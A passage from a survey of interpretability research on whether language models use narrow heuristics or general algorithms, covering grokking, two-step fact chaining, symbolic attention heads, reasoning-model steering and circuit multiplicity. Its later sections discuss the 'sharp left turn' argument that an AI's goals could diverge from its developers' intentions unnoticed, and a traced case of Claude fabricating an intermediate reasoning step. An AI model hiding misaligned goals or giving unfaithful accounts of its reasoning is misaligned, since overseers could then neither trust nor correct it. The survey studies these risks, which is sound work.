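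There were 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 single facts. The researchers included all of them in the training data but kept 5% out of every training combination. This allowed two tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New combinations of facts that also appeared in training combinations | almost perfect, after very long training |
| Combinations of facts that had appeared only on their own | no success, even after 2 million steps |

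The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on the first test had not exceeded 9.2%. It needed around 50 times as many steps to become nearly perfect on that test, another case of grokking.

The network fails the second test because of the order of its layers. The lower layers, up to layer 5, use "Barack" and "wife" to find Michelle. The layers above them use "Michelle" and "born in" to find 1964. Information passes through the layers only once, so any fact used in the second step must also be stored in the upper layers. Training encourages this second copy only if the fact has served as a second step in some training combination. A fact that appeared only on its own stays in the lower layers, where the second step can't use it.

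The researchers then trained a network to compare two entities, for example by age. This task also requires two facts, but neither depends on the other. The network looks up both ages in parallel in its lower layers and compares them in the upper ones, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After grokking, it could compare entities whose facts had never appeared in a training comparison.

In a harder version, the training data gave no values for some entities, only comparisons with other entities. The trained network got 99.3% of the test questions right and had inferred most of the missing values.

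Wang and colleagues explain the grokking by the number of facts each method has to store. In the main experiment, the training data contained about 7.2 combinations for each of the 38,000 facts that could appear in combinations:

memorizing = 38,000 × (1 + 7.2) ≈ 312,000 facts

chaining = at most 2 × 38,000 = 76,000 facts

The chaining circuit needs to store far fewer facts, so weight decay should eventually favour it, as Varma and colleagues argued for modular addition. With 18 combinations per fact, memorizing would require storing 722,000 facts, while the maximum for chaining would stay the same. At that ratio, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

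Adding more entities without changing the ratio did not speed up generalization. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that generalization depends on the distribution of the data rather than its size, contrary to earlier explanations based on a critical dataset size. The results for modular addition may be consistent with this, because the addition table has a fixed number of entries, so a larger training set also includes more examples for each number.

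So the network had learned a general rule that it could apply to only some of its facts. In a variant whose layers share weights, the second step can use the same stored facts as the first. This variant did better on the facts from the second test, which supports the explanation.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, warns that toy models and synthetic data limit how far such findings generalize. Results from models trained on ordinary text are less encouraging. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, stated three times that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The best models reached only about 50%, and most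 of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. The task is about as simple as a two-step question can be, though it differs from the Dallas question because the facts are in the prompt.

The Claude results show that larger or better-trained models can do more, at least with well-known facts. If they store facts as Wang and colleagues' network did, two-step reasoning should work best for facts that are often combined in the training text. A model is also most likely to learn shortcuts for those facts. Questions about Texas therefore can't show that a model can chain any two facts it has learned. A better test would use facts that the model can recall but that never served as a second step in its training text.

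### Variables and rules

Some reasoning depends on a pattern rather than on facts about the world. In the sequence "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe", the next item should be "ks", because the third item in each group repeats the first. The items are arbitrary tokens, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Copying what followed an earlier "ixe" doesn't help either, because "ixe" hasn't appeared before.

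Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this pattern, called ABA, and the pattern ABB, in which the third item repeats the second. Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of such problems right after two examples. The researchers found three kinds of attention heads that work in order:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the items in each example and record the role of the last one. In "iac ilege iac", they record that the third item has the same role as the first, A.
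2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, read these roles from the examples and predict the role of the next item, which is again A.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the item that has role A in the current group and copy it, which gives "ks".

The main test separates a token from its role. Compare the first prompt with "ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks", which follows ABB. Both prompts have the same third items, "iac" and "ptest", and the same right answer, "ks". If a head's output at those positions carried only the token, copying it from the second prompt to the first should change nothing. If it carries the role, the first prompt should now follow ABB, and the answer should change to "ixe". Yang and colleagues scored each head by

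effect = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") after patching − (the same difference before patching).

A small group of heads had a clear positive effect. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the first two kinds of heads was over 98% accurate on tokens it had not seen in training. Those outputs still contain some information about the specific tokens, so the variables are not perfectly abstract.

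The researchers examined 13 models from four families. They found all three kinds of heads in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, which solved nearly every problem when given ten examples. The much older GPT-2 models did badly, and the researchers found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them.

Symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across the attention heads in Llama-3.1 70B, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with ordinary induction scores, but 0.86 with scores for carrying function vectors. This helps to explain how function-vector heads can identify a task from a few examples. On tasks like this one, a function vector may represent the role that the next item should have.

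Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in two other tasks, letter-string analogies and word analogies. The heads for ABA and ABB problems overlapped moderately to strongly with those for letter strings. For word analogies, the correlations were lower and sometimes negative, even between two relations in the same task. So a model can use one general strategy for several tasks without always using the same heads.

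### Which data lead to rules instead of shortcuts

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on ABA and ABB problems to find out when such variables form. After training, they replaced the average activation for one role with that for the other at the third item. The flip rate is the share of problems in which the network then gives the answer that the opposite rule would require. They measured it when each network first reached 95% accuracy:

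| Different tokens in the data | Rules in the data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The networks with 100 tokens could solve new problems whether they had trained on two rules or ten, but only those trained on ten appeared to use abstract roles. Those trained on two apparently relied on simple statistics about the tokens. Measuring accuracy on similar problems would not have revealed this difference.

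Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which each token always had the same role, then reversed the roles in the test. With two rules, networks with 100 tokens failed this test, while those with more tokens passed. When training continued far beyond the usual stopping point, the flip rates of networks with 50 or 100 tokens eventually rose sharply. These networks had also switched to abstract roles, a change that resembles grokking.

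Architecture mattered little. The researchers removed several parts of the transformer's design that seem useful for handling variables, and flip rates still reached about 90–100%. Even plain MLPs, which have no attention, showed the same signs of abstract roles.

The trained transformers also differed from Llama after detecting the rule. They rotated the vectors for the two candidate items so that the right one reached the output, without using symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Varied data may therefore lead quite reliably to an abstract solution without determining how the network implements it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) likewise reports symbolic structure in networks that probably did not start with it, but notes that networks can deviate from precise symbols.

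Shortcuts and general steps are thus partly different stages of learning. A shortcut often comes first because it is easier to learn, and it can persist if it never fails on the training data. Wang and colleagues found this for facts, and Li and Webb found it for rules. A large language model's training text is extremely varied, but it may contain very few examples of a particular kind of reasoning.

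### Models trained to reason at length

Current models often write out many steps before they answer. They then don't need a second copy of each fact, because the model can write "Michelle" and look up her birth year in a new pass through all its layers. Developers train models to do this in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many solutions and training rewards the successful ones. In distillation, the model imitates solutions written by a stronger model.

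Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked what this training adds to the base model, the model as it was before. They studied nine pairs, each consisting of a base model and a version of it trained to reason, which they call a thinking model. For each pair, they built a hybrid in three stages:

1. They sorted the sentences in the thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, using a small network trained on its activations. Checking a result or going back to try another approach would be typical steps.
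2. For each kind, they found a vector that makes the base model more likely to take that step when added to its residual stream.
3. They let the base model write the solution while the thinking model ran alongside. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add.

If the base model can already carry out the steps, the hybrid should do almost as well as the thinking model. The measure is

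gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy).

Three of the pairs start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the fairest comparison. These are their scores on MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems:

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
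| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

On three sets of maths problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, but about 10% for the four distilled models. The paper's title therefore fits reinforcement learning much better than distillation. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards a model for using what it can already do, while a distilled model has to imitate steps that may be new to it. They acknowledge that their vectors might be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

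Control experiments on two of the reinforcement learning pairs support the method. Choosing the kind of step at random lowered the share of the gap recovered from about 77% to 20–28%, and random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model. In the reinforcement learning pairs, the researchers steered about 5–12% of the tokens, so the base model wrote most of each solution without steering.

For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered 88–94% of the gap on simple word problems but only 49–60% on the two harder sets. Up to half of the improvement on harder problems may therefore come from something other than better timing of familiar steps.

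The vectors also don't show how the base model carries out a step. A vector that makes it check a result could trigger one general checking procedure or many narrow ones. Determining when to check may itself require reasoning, for example to detect a likely error in an intermediate result. In the hybrid, the thinking model still determines this.

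## What the cases share, where they differ and how far the evidence reaches

Most of the nine cases combine narrow parts with a wider mechanism, and several look general on one test and narrow on another, so the nine don't separate clearly into heuristics and general algorithms. The table compares how wide a range of inputs one part handles in each case, whether other tasks reuse that part, and whether the model succeeds beyond its training examples.

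| Case | Inputs that one part serves | Reuse in other tasks | Success beyond the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | every sum, though single neurons are unreliable | only one task | nearly all held-out sums |
| Othello-GPT | mostly a few board patterns | helps with counting discs, less with other new tasks | legal moves in new games, more errors late in a game |
| Arithmetic heuristics | a range, a digit pattern or a remainder | two operations share about half of their neurons | not tested |
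| Rotating numbers | numbers at regular intervals | good for subtraction, weaker elsewhere | held-out sums in the same range only |
| Shared addition | some positions on a number circle, or one pair of last digits | sums, dates, times, tables and citations | not tested |
| Induction heads | any repeated token | any text that repeats itself | random sequences |
| Learning from examples | many examples of many tasks | the same few heads identify many tasks | new regression problems, but not much larger inputs |
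| Name circuit | any names in one kind of sentence | large overlap with a colour task, little with comparing years | partly works in reworded sentences |
| Multi-step reasoning | any token with a given role | partial, across languages and puzzles | new combinations, but only of facts already used in combinations |

The last column is nearly empty for arithmetic in language models, the case researchers disagree about most. For most of these models, nobody outside the developer knows which sums were in the training text, so outside researchers can't tell which sums fall beyond the training range. Pythia and OLMo have public training data, so researchers could properly test them on sums beyond that range.

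The mechanisms in the lower half of the table are largely attention heads that find and move information. The narrow rules are mostly MLP neurons that compute something from it. This may be a real division of labour, since finding the right word works much the same way in any text. But some of the contrast would arise simply because there are far more neurons than heads. GPT-J has 448 attention heads and about 459,000 MLP neurons, so each neuron can be far more specialized.

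### Why some mechanisms are general and others narrow

Diversity of training data is the best-supported cause, because several teams changed only the data and saw the mechanism change. Li and Webb's small networks switched to abstract roles when trained on more rules, and other networks could solve new regression tasks only after training on many such tasks. Data diversity also helps explain why copying is more general than arithmetic. The same copying mechanism helps predict almost any repetitive text, whereas most individual sums are rare.

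The role of capacity is less clear. A network with spare capacity can store separate rules, which may be what happened in Othello-GPT. If spare capacity were the main cause of separate rules, larger models should share less, but Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model does. The two models may also differ in their training, so size may not explain the difference. The Pythia models differ in size but were trained on the same text, and the larger ones handle the name task with a similar algorithm and more components. In these models, extra capacity seems to have added more components of the same kind rather than different rules.

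More data can't remove the limits on what a network can compute in one pass. Othello-GPT has too few layers to update the board move by move, and a network that chains two facts needs a second copy of the later fact in its upper layers. Even when a network can represent a general method, training may not produce it. Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformer could represent long multiplication but never learned it with ordinary training.

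Tokenization affects which methods are easy for a model to learn. Gemma 2 9B, which tokenizes each digit separately, has arithmetic circuits arranged differently from those in Llama3-8B, and one transformer learned four-digit multiplication only when spaces separated the digits. The heuristics found in Llama's arithmetic may therefore reflect its tokenizer as much as how language models learn in general.

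Some of the variation comes from the level at which researchers examine a network. The neurons of a modular addition network resemble separate rules when examined one at a time, but not when examined as a group. Whole MLP blocks look general because almost every task uses them.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how much the choice between studying neurons and studying features can matter, even when the model and task stay the same. GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones across many starting years. Goodfire examined features instead, using the kind of replacement model that Anthropic used for Claude, and some of the features looked like entries in a lookup table. One feature affected the answer only for starting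 years from 1706 to 1714, and another only for 1711.

Goodfire had selected the features using only the 1711 prompt, which probably explains part of the difference. The tool also tends to produce narrow features, because its training rewards features for firing rarely. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a large and sparse enough set of features would have one feature for each example. One general mechanism can also appear as several features, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of generalization they detect as a lower bound.

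### Selected prompts, small models and familiar patterns

Most of these studies analyze only the prompts that a model answers correctly. This is sensible for studying how a model succeeds, but it excludes the failures that would reveal a narrow rule. For example, a shortcut that works on half of all questions would appear to work on every question if researchers studied only that half.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. Each model answered nearly every individual step correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. The models often stopped at the middle step, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The neuron analysis covered only 10 or 11 of the 20 questions for each model.

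Studying only single-token answers leaves out the many tasks in which a model builds its answer over several passes. Most of the models studied have only a few billion parameters, although the exceptions include 70-billion-parameter Llama models and Claude. Extrapolating from small models is risky because reuse can look different in larger ones, as it did for the name and colour tasks in GPT-2.

Ablation can also make a part look like a general mechanism when it carries no information about the question. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and a group chosen on one set of questions had nearly the same effect on new ones. But replacing their activations with values from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every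 question. The neurons apparently supplied a constant that the rest of the network needed.

Researchers also tend to find patterns they already have names for, a limit that Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge for their types of heuristic. The circles in modular addition were unfamiliar, and Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood that method only in retrospect. Familiar labels can also be wrong. In a study of the language model BERT cited by Sharkey and colleagues, people gave the same direction in the model's activations very different meanings depending on which texts the examples came from. Even arbitrary directions often have plausible interpretations, so a label is weak evidence until researchers can use it to predict what an intervention will do.

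Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude, and they call the cases they published from that quarter a biased sample. These cases show that certain mechanisms exist, but not what share of the model's behaviour depends on them. The bias may well favour tidy mechanisms, since thousands of weak rules would be hard to trace in a graph. This would be the opposite of the streetlight effect in neuron studies, which favours simple rules.

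Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways in almost every prompt they could trace. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one pathway led from features for Jordan to "basketball", while another promoted sports in general because the prompt contained the word "sport". Asking whether a heuristic or a general algorithm produced a given answer may therefore be the wrong question, because both can contribute to it.

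### One task, many circuits

Li and Subramani used two standard methods to find circuits for the same task, and the circuits overlapped by only 0.23. There may be no single correct circuit to find, so the low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that either method is bad.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested this on the name task in GPT-2. They searched for a small set of connections that could choose the right name with all other connections set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the connections already found, minimizing

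task error + λₛ × size + λ꜀ × incompleteness + λₒ × overlap with earlier circuits,

where each λ sets the weight of a goal. Incompleteness is high if the rest of the model can still do the task without the circuit. The search produced two circuits, A with 1,158 connections and B with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On other grammar and code tasks, pairs of successful circuits overlapped by 5–11%.

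Repeated searches produced circuits with few connections in common. Twenty circuits for the name task shared only 11 of 7,382 connections. Without the penalty, when the searches differed only in their random starting points, all the circuits shared 20 of 6,560 connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that discovered circuits are meaningful, but that researchers should stop presenting any one of them as "the" mechanism for a task.

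They also argue that the different circuits are all active in normal operation. But their figures make it hard to see A and B as independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the remaining model chooses the right name only 46% of the time, about the same as guessing. B can do the task when everything else is switched off, but it can't replace A when the rest of the model is intact. The 96 missing connections may be crucial to B, or connections outside both circuits may interfere with it.

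Some of the circuits may also succeed by shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found one with just three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to a late attention head, then to the output. It has no separate step for detecting the repeated name and steering attention away from it. Earlier work on the name circuit had classed the same head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. If "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head should lower "John" more. The circuit could then be a heuristic that favours the less frequent name, inside a model that normally uses a fuller algorithm.

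When Chen and colleagues banned these three connections, their search failed on the full task but succeeded on each of the two word orders separately. They take this as evidence that no individual connection is essential. But with a fixed word order, the correct name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by copying the name in that position. High accuracy on a narrow set of prompts doesn't show that a circuit uses the model's usual method.

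In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits with different connections can work in similar ways. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to copy a word from an earlier sequence, using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, even repeated searches using words from the same frequency range produced circuits with an average overlap of only 0.39. But connections found for only one range improved performance on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on that range.

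The known copying algorithm was the most stable part of the circuits. Between 85% and 100% of the connections linking previous-token heads to induction heads appeared in the circuits for every frequency range. The connections that appeared in only some ranges belonged disproportionately to heads that mostly attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely, so the differences between these circuits did not mean that they used different algorithms.

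*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes that such circuits are generally interchangeable. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings on the name task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. The most common conclusion (41%) was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers, and the second most common (28%) was that it is in late ones. The circuits' behaviour agreed little more than chance, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

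The two studies used different standards for what counts as a circuit. Nearly all the circuits that Makou and colleagues compared kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had just ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and about half passed a test of how much damage removing them does. Such circuits may be unable to do the task alone, so they could easily behave differently. The early and late conclusions are also compatible with one algorithm, because the model has to detect the repeated name before it can copy the other one. Still, a reader who sees only one of these analyses could be badly misled.

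Groups of neurons can be redundant too. Yavuz changed the answers to two-step questions by replacing the activations of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that could each change the answer alone. In most of these cases, the model only weakly preferred the right answer, so a small effect from almost any relevant neurons may have been enough to change it.

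Even the algorithm can be ambiguous in very small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every candidate circuit, and many reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Two different algorithms also passed a strict test of whether interventions have the predicted effects. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to detect a wrong account. A wrong account of addition would be much less likely to correctly predict the results of thousands of swaps between sums and dates by accident.

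A circuit diagram isn't enough to determine whether a model uses heuristics or a general algorithm. "The name circuit" is best read as one good description of how GPT-2 does the task, though others may be possible.

### From one pass to long reasoning

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a single pass through the network, which produces one token. Narrow rules can do much more in current models, which write out long reasoning and can often run code or use other tools. For example, column addition needs a table of only 200 narrow rules, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry (10 × 10 × 2). A model that has memorized the table can carry out a general algorithm, adding numbers of any length, if it writes down each digit and carry. With a calculator, the model only has to recognize which calculation to request.

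Long procedures require reliable steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself will complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A model's ability to detect and correct mistakes can therefore matter as much as its accuracy on any single step.

Some mechanistic evidence suggests that written reasoning uses familiar components, such as induction-like heads. In a study of Llama-2 7B by Dutta and colleagues, as described by Makou and colleagues, the same induction-like heads helped with decisions, copying and inductive reasoning. Heads identified for inductive reasoning alone kept accuracy above 90% on all these subtasks. The model also had several parallel routes to the answer, which drew on the written reasoning, the question or the examples in the prompt. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the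 study found that models follow the written steps and use shortcuts at the same time.

The written steps are therefore an unreliable guide to the mechanism. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer to make up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Researchers would have to look inside the model to detect this, but current tools are slow. Lindsey and colleagues usually needed one to two hours to understand the graph for one prompt, not counting follow-up experiments. At an hour per token, a chain of 10,000 tokens would take more than a year of continuous work.

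Long reasoning might be better described as a series of moves between states such as planning, calculating and checking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses similar work from the 1990s, which sorted the internal states of recurrent networks into groups and described each network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to its input. Researchers who described a language model's reasoning this way would still have to find out how the model carries out each move.

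## What the findings imply about sudden generalization

The evidence from inside language models is relevant to the dispute over whether general intelligence has a core that a system could acquire all at once. But the number of parts in a mechanism doesn't determine how suddenly an ability appears.

### The compact-core argument

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts a "sharp left turn". He expects a developer to eventually train a system that works well far outside its training data and can master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. He cites humans as a precedent, because they landed on the moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering.

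Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons rest on a simple logical structure, just as countless facts about pooling and dividing apples rest on a few laws of arithmetic. Good capabilities therefore form "something like an attractor well", a state that training tends to reach from many starting points. Soares adds that a system could become much more capable without reasoning perfectly or redesigning itself, since humans far outperform chimpanzees despite reasoning quite imperfectly and never having redesigned themselves.

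Eliezer Yudkowsky argues along similar lines in *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He holds that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why general intelligence exists, rather than only many unrelated special-purpose solutions. On his account, training can find this structure because both wrong beliefs and bad methods of forming beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which lets training correct them.

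Neither writer expects goals to receive the same correction, because a system can behave well on every training example while pursuing a goal that causes harm in other situations. So they expect a system's abilities to generalize further than its alignment, the match between its goals and its developers' intentions. If the gain in ability were sudden, developers would have little time to discover the mismatch.

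The post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* treats general intelligence as all or nothing, like Turing-completeness, a machine's ability to run any computation. The requirements for Turing-completeness are low, but a machine that falls just short of them differs in kind from one that meets them. Similarly, the post argues, a system can learn to model either any new kind of thing or only the kinds its training prepared it for.

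The post puts language models in the prepared group. In its example, a model is given a made-up variable name with the value −1 and asked for 3 plus that variable. The model answers 2, although it has probably never seen the name used as a variable. The post suggests that the model has a module for equations, with slots for names and values, and puts the new name into a slot. Broader modules for mathematics or philosophy would work the same way. On this view, induction heads and function vectors are also prepared machinery, and finding them is little evidence about whether a true core could form in some other system. Evidence from language models therefore can't refute this version of the argument or give it much support.

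The comparison with arithmetic is easier to check. Yudkowsky describes a system that trains on many arithmetic problems until its machinery reflects "the common coherent core of arithmetic". Small networks trained only on modular addition do roughly this. The evidence from language models is more mixed. Some of their addition neurons are used for both sums and dates, while other arithmetic neurons look like separate rules. So a subject can have a simple core without a network learning it cleanly, though these language models are fairly small and larger ones may come closer.

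### The case for piecemeal progress

Much of the compact-core argument rests on human history. Soares points out that the arrival of humans sharply raised the records for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity among animals. Quintin Pope attributes this jump to culture in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023).

Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and only small genetic changes carried over. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution did (1.2 billion / 10,000 = 120,000). Human capabilities grew rapidly when people began to pass knowledge on, without a sudden improvement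 in the brain.

Pope argues that AI developers have no such reserve because they already spend most of their computing power on long training runs for single large models. He also attributes the breadth of human ability to culture, which gave people "training data" on more and more subjects. The human case is therefore no reason to expect AI to suddenly become more general without broader data.

This argument concerns data, not circuits, so it doesn't rule out a compact core, and broad data might be what makes one form. Pope also accepts that progress could become very fast if AI systems take over AI research or gather their own training data. He expects those gains to be less abrupt than the human gain was, and thinks researchers could study both processes in existing systems first.

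Quintin Pope holds that once we understand what caused the jump in human capabilities, and see that the cause doesn't apply to AI, we should stop citing evolution altogether. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison. The objection seems sound, but Pope is still right that if culture caused the jump, the jump is weak evidence that a reasoning core suddenly appeared in the brain. A defender of the core can still ask why only humans developed a culture that accumulates so much, since this may have first required a change in the brain.

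The record of AI so far doesn't settle whether capabilities will generalize suddenly. In a comment on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, one reader expects capabilities to keep growing fairly smoothly, which would let developers learn from each generation of models. The person replying admits to being uncharitable and restates this as the claim that no sharp left turn will happen because none has happened yet. A smooth record counts against the theory only if the theory predicted an earlier jump. Soares expects little further warning before the turn, which he concedes is an inconvenient property of his view, but he says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

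### Many sudden gains, one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give the piecemeal view a mechanism. They propose that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible skills, which they call quanta. One quantum might retrieve a fact and another might run a small algorithm. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. If the share of examples that need quantum number k is proportional to

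k^(−(α+1)),

then a model that has learned the first n quanta has an avoidable loss (the part that more learning could remove) proportional to

n^(−α).

If α = 0.4, doubling the number of quanta reduces the avoidable loss to 2^(−0.4) ≈ 76% of its previous value. The model learns each quantum suddenly, but most quanta affect so few examples that the average loss falls smoothly.

To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks. Each subtask used a different set of three bits out of 100, and the network had to compute whether an odd number of them were ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. On each subtask, networks failed below a certain size or amount of data and succeeded above it, while the average loss across subtasks followed a smooth power law.

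The evidence from language is weaker. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a smooth process might be simpler, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run per model size. They also grouped 10,000 predictions by the similarity of their gradients, hoping that each group would correspond to a skill. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is not a strict test of it.

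If the theory holds, researchers could use how often the training text requires a skill to predict when a model will learn it. For example, if a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and one text in a million contains an example, a model would need about a billion texts. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models trained repeatedly on a limited dataset, and assumes that repetition doesn't create new rare skills. That assumption fits Pope's claim that new generality requires new data.

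### When skills depend on one another

The original theory treats quanta as independent, which is doubtful. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. The paper offers a "domino" model, in which finishing one skill triggers learning the next, and reports that this model's predictions seem closer to published results. It doesn't claim that the model fully describes how performance scales.

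Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build dependence into the theory. They estimate that

time to learn a skill ∝ conditional complexity / demand,

where demand is the share of examples that need the skill, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is given what the network has already learned. Computing x⁸ directly is hard, for example, but a network that can square a number only has to do so three times.

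Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 independent tasks. It learned each one abruptly, yet the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for a typical task. They then designed 32 tasks, each combining a part of its own with a part shared with other tasks. The answer was 0 when both parts were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only a task's own part can answer correctly when that part is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its average loss should be half a bit. On the task they highlight, the loss paused at exactly that level and collapsed when the network learned the shared part.

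So a model can learn some of the parts it needs for a task but still lack one that many other tasks also need. If enough tasks depend on the same missing part, the model should improve at all of them at about the same time once it learns that part. From the outside, it would look as if the model had acquired a general core, even if the new part did only one small job.

How often each task appears in training can influence whether a network first learns parts it can reuse across tasks or learns shortcuts instead. In another experiment, some tasks built on the answer to a simpler one. When a complex task appeared only 1.1 times as often as the simple one, the network learned the simple one first and could build on it. When it appeared five times as often, the network mostly learned the complex tasks directly.

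### From mechanism to tempo

The compact-core argument moves from a claim about mechanism (general reasoning is simple) to a claim about tempo (it will arrive suddenly). Small and large mechanisms can each appear quickly or slowly, though, and researchers have examples or clear models of all four combinations:

| Mechanism | Sudden gain | Gradual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | induction heads form in a short part of training | number circles in language models grow smoothly |
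| Many parts | several skills become reliable together, or the last missing one arrives | arithmetic heuristics build up in Pythia |

Induction heads are the best evidence that a compact mechanism can produce a sudden gain in ability. The circuit needs only two kinds of attention heads, and neither helps much with copying until both work. But the gain was limited to using repeated text. No one has observed a mechanism whose formation improved reasoning in most subjects at once.

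A compact mechanism can also develop slowly. In grokking, the algorithm for modular addition formed over thousands of epochs before test performance jumped, so the change looks gradual or sudden depending on whether researchers measure the mechanism or the behaviour. The attention heads that carry function vectors also strengthened gradually in the Pythia models.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* accepts that a core could form before it has much effect. At first it might have little computing power, or older heuristics might override it most of the time. The post argues that this offers little reassurance, because researchers experimenting on such a system would mostly learn about the heuristics. It suggests monitoring the network during training and stopping as soon as the core appears, but adds that the tools for this don't exist yet. Grokking illustrates the difficulty,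 since Nanda and colleagues could track the algorithm as it formed only after they had studied the finished network.

When many parts each make a small, separate contribution, as Pythia's arithmetic heuristics do, performance naturally improves smoothly. But having many parts doesn't guarantee smooth improvement.

Suppose a task needs ten skills, each works with probability p, failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance of success is then p¹⁰:

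| Reliability of each skill | Success on the task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a task requires ten skills that fail independently, raising each skill's success rate from 80% to 95% raises the task's success rate from 11% to 60%. No new mechanism has appeared, and anyone who had measured the skills separately could have predicted the change. The increase is smaller if the skills tend to fail on the same inputs. If they always failed together, the task's success rate would rise only from 80% to 95%.

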